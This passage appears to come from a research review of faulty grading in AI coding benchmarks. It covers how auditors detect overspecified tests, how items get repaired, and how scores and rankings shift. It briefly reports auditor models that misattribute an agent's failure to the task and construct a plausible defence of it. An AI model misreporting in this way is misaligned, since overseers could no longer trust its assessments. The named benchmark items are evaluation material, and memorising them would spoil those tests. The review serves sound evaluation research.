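The item pylint-4661 illustrates the 61%. A user asked Pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The hidden test instead required the directory for cached files. None of the top 30 submissions passed this test, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

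Most of the 29% came from five items, which account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed. On the other 74 items, only 8% of the patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the passing patches from the five items and found that on four of those items, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The forced loosening had removed a fair requirement on these items, so incomplete patches passed.

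In a further run, the model saw no comments from the judges and could leave any item unchanged, whether flagged or not. It left all 79 unflagged items unchanged and loosened 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the patches that had failed passed. This supports the judges less than it seems to, because the model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the judges and may have repeated its own opinion.

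### Why the gain is an upper bound

If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 items, with a median of 45. That would raise scores by up to 12 percentage points. Forced loosening on the unflagged items added only 2 to 6.

Aggarwal and Hu treat the larger gains as an upper bound because a patch can pass the loosened tests and still be wrong in the part those tests no longer check. The three checks confirm that the new tests detect the original bug and accept the patches that passed before, but not that the new tests are strict enough. For pylint-4661, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that names Pylint and avoids the old locations. A patch that put the data in */tmp/pylint* would pass, although nothing in the issue supports storing it in a folder for temporary files.

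Subtracting the 29% from the 61% wouldn't give a corrected figure, because the forced edits removed requirements that the judges had considered fair. A better estimate would need programmers to review a random sample of the 1,331 patches that passed. The bound also covers only the flagged items, and patches may be losing a little more credit on tests that the judges missed.

### An auditor for every kind of fault

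Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe a broader tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. This AI agent reads a task's question, files, reference solution and grader, and looks for faults in the instructions, software environment or grading. In a second mode, it also reads records of models' attempts. The team released the tool in May 2026 after running it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks.

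That figure covers much more than solution-only facts. In one item, the question asks what kind of building a painting was made for, and the reference answer is a royal palace. The painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the reference answer is wrong. The rates vary by field, from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety benchmarks, where graders often use rubrics or AI judges.

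Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked Auto Benchmark Audit against an independent set of fixes, which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed for 22 tasks. Those tasks contained 21 issues that could have confused a solver. The tool found 14 of them (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. Its *precision*, the share of its findings that matched an issue the maintainers fixed, was 58.3%, or 70.8% with partial matches. The true precision is probably higher because the maintainers didn't fix everything. People also reviewed 11 of the tool's findings on other tasks and fully agreed with 8.

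One of the issues it missed was a plain solution-only fact. In the task *query-optimize*, the test required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't forbid changes to it.

### A flag can be right for the wrong reason

An auditor may flag a faulty item but describe a problem that isn't there. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which takes defects that benchmark makers acknowledged when they updated their benchmarks and tests whether an AI agent can find them in the original versions. Counting any flag on a faulty item as a success overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. A system based on GPT-5.4 correctly identified 35% to 60% of the defects.

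Auto Benchmark Audit's 66.7% is therefore the safer of its two detection rates, because it counts only flags that identify the same underlying cause. Aggarwal and Hu's 89% counts flags even if the judges named the wrong requirement. That mistake is less likely with their judges, who look for only one kind of fault. Their loosening experiment also supports the judges' findings, since at least one failed patch passed on 86 of the 108 items after the model received the requirements the judges had named. Even so, 89% isn't comparable with 66.7% or 60%, which come from looking for many kinds of fault at once.

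Auditors that see failed attempts can also wrongly attribute an agent's own failure to the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models tend to do this and construct a plausible defence of the agent. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked for this error and found that their tool also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so agents' failures alone didn't explain its findings.

### Looking only for unstated text

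*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) presents a detector for mismatches between an issue and the pull request that fixed it. One of the detector's five patterns, "Unspecified Literal", covers a kind of solution-only fact. It applies when a test requires a fixed value, such as a message or number, that the original patch introduced and that doesn't appear in the issue.

This definition is narrow enough for a detector to apply well. On SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 coding tasks, people found the pattern in 387 (15.9%). PAIChecker scored 89.6 out of 100 for this pattern with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52.4 with the weakest of the four models tested, on a measure that combines detection rate with precision.

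But in SWE-bench Verified, Wang, Xu and He found only one item with the pattern, while Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117. Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Wang, Xu and He's pattern covers only unspecified literals, which excludes required function names, list orders and extra features. They count some extra features under another pattern, "scope creep", which covers 22 items. Their count of one also seems too low by their own rule, because the "0-0-0" required in django-16667 fits it, but the item they counted is from a different project, Astropy.

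### Three ways to repair an item

After finding an overspecified criterion, an item's makers can loosen it, add the missing fact to the question, or drop the item.

| Repair | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the criterion | Choices that the solver should make | Wrong answers pass |
| Add the fact to the question | Arbitrary names and formats that the grader needs | The question gives away part of the work |
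| Drop the item | Items that nobody can repair at a reasonable cost | The benchmark becomes easier and narrower |

Some items can be repaired either by adding the missing fact to the instructions or by changing the test so that it doesn't depend on that fact. One Terminal-Bench task asks the solver to run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The test looks for the control channel at */tmp/qemu-monitor.sock*, but the instructions don't mention this location. The makers could add it, or write a test that finds whatever channel the solver set up. Adding the location is easier and gives away almost nothing, while a test that handled every possible channel would be longer and could have its own bugs.

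Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired that benchmark and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. For *query-optimize*, they put the rule against changing the database in the instructions. The original instructions would have allowed a solver to speed up the query by adding an index to the database, for example. Loosening the test instead would have been worse if the makers wanted solvers to improve the query without changing the database.

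They also found that some proposed repairs fixed only the failure someone had noticed. These repairs widened the test's text pattern until a particular good answer passed, but other good answers may still fail, and bad ones may now pass. Their own rule for mismatches is that the test should accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject all others. Following this rule made some tests stricter.

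Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) repaired part of SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. Aggarwal and Hu report that the team collected 119 items publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Those tests required specific text, data types, orderings or behaviour at boundary values that the question hadn't specified. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged the original versions of 57 of those 75 items, but also 201 of the benchmark's other 656 items. If most of those flags are right, repairing only what users report leaves most of the faulty items unrepaired. The revised items may still contain other unfair checks, so Aggarwal and Hu didn't use them as examples of items known to be fine.

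Adding tests to catch wrong patches can make grading depend on details found only in the reference solution. The SWE-ABS team generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified with the original patches in view. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 items depended on particular behaviour of the original patch, and revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation.

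Dropping items takes the least work, but the loss isn't spread evenly. Removing every item that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged in SWE-bench Verified would remove 26 of the 45 that developers expected to take over an hour. Dropping flagged items would also give anyone who prefers a higher score a reason to flag more of them. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish their audit results and show a second score for the cleaner subset beside the original one. It points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each item, so outsiders can't calculate that second score from those audits.

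### What happens to the scores

Removing flagged items nearly always raises scores. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report average gains of about 10 points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The size of these gains is easy to misread. Models fail flagged items more often partly because those items are harder, and removing any group of hard items would raise the average score.

In Aggarwal and Hu's figures, the top 30 submissions average about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, and dropping the flagged items would raise that to 88%. Keeping those items and crediting every patch that passed the loosened tests would add at most about 9 points. So at least 4 points of the 13-point gain come from removing items that the submissions failed even under the loosened tests.

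Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents (each a model combined with the software that lets it use a computer) on Terminal-Bench before and after they repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 points. Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%. The old tests for those tasks had often rejected valid solutions. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fairer tests did little for agents that could rarely solve them.

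### Why studies disagree about rankings

Ding removed the affected tests from a coding benchmark and found that the overall ranking held up. Other studies report shifts ranging from small to large.

| Study | What changed | Systems compared | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | 28 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks repaired | 19 | 3 places |
| Wang, Xu and He | 68 of 500 SWE-bench Verified items dropped | 131 | 5 places |
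| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | All flagged SWE-bench Verified items dropped | Top 15 shown | 8 places |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Newly passing SWE-bench Verified patches credited | 30 | 10 places |

Much of the disagreement comes from how close together the systems' scores were. Aggarwal and Hu's top 30 submissions passed between 353 and 396 items, a spread of 43. Their gains ranged from 33 to 60 items, enough to change the order. The submission that started third, with 394 items, would finish first with 439, and one of the two tied for first would drop to third with 437. Buchanan and colleagues compared agents with a much wider range of scores, so a change of a few points moves few of them past a neighbour.

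The studies also report changes in ranking differently, which makes their results seem further apart than they are. Aggarwal and Hu report that 28 of 30 submissions changed rank, while Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 30 scores that Aggarwal and Hu publish give a rank correlation of about 0.87, so the order changed more in their study but was still recognisably the same. Similarly, 84 of 131 systems changed rank in the PAIChecker study, but most of those moved only one or two places.

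Rankings also depend on which faults are removed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues saw the largest changes in rank when they dropped items with any reported issue, including minor ones. When they dropped only items with major issues, most systems in the top 15 moved by no more than two places. Several of these studies also removed other kinds of faults along with solution-only facts, so their results don't isolate the effect of unfair criteria.

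The spread from 33 to 60 gained items suggests that some top submissions met the hidden requirements more often than others, whether from memory or habit, though some of the newly passing patches may be wrong. A difference of that size could change which of two closely ranked systems someone chooses, but the original order is probably still reliable for separating strong systems from weak ones.

### The missing test for written rubrics

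A search found no comparable validation of written rubrics. Such a validation would take criteria that experts had already identified as overspecified and criteria they considered fair, and measure how many of each a checker flags. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for AI judges, observes that most earlier work on rubric quality examines a single property, such as a rubric's structure or whether judges agree when they use it. Neither of these properties shows whether a criterion is fair.

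Human audits of rubrics often don't directly check whether a correct answer could fail. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, two auditors instead check whether each sampled rubric fits the skill it should measure, covers the main conditions for success, and relies on evidence that the grader can see.

The closest work found is *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They call a criterion unfair if attempts that do what the task asks still fail it, and they look for such criteria by comparing several attempts at the same spreadsheet task. Their finished rubrics failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's checker had accepted, while a simpler rubric failed 2.6% of them. But that checker accepts a spreadsheet only if it matches a reference workbook in every cell the task is about. The result therefore shows that the rubrics accept answers that agree with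 the reference, but it is little evidence that they accept correct answers that differ from it.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to solution-only facts, Hasanbeig and colleagues revised rubrics using attempts by models from three different families. This changed 20 rubrics that an earlier check with a single attempt had accepted. AI reviewers examined 19 of the revisions and judged 11 better, 4 neutral and 4 worse. They also judged the reference workbook wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. When several models disagree with a rubric, it is therefore worth rechecking the reference. But models can share a mistake, and one revised rubric accepted an error that all three models had made.
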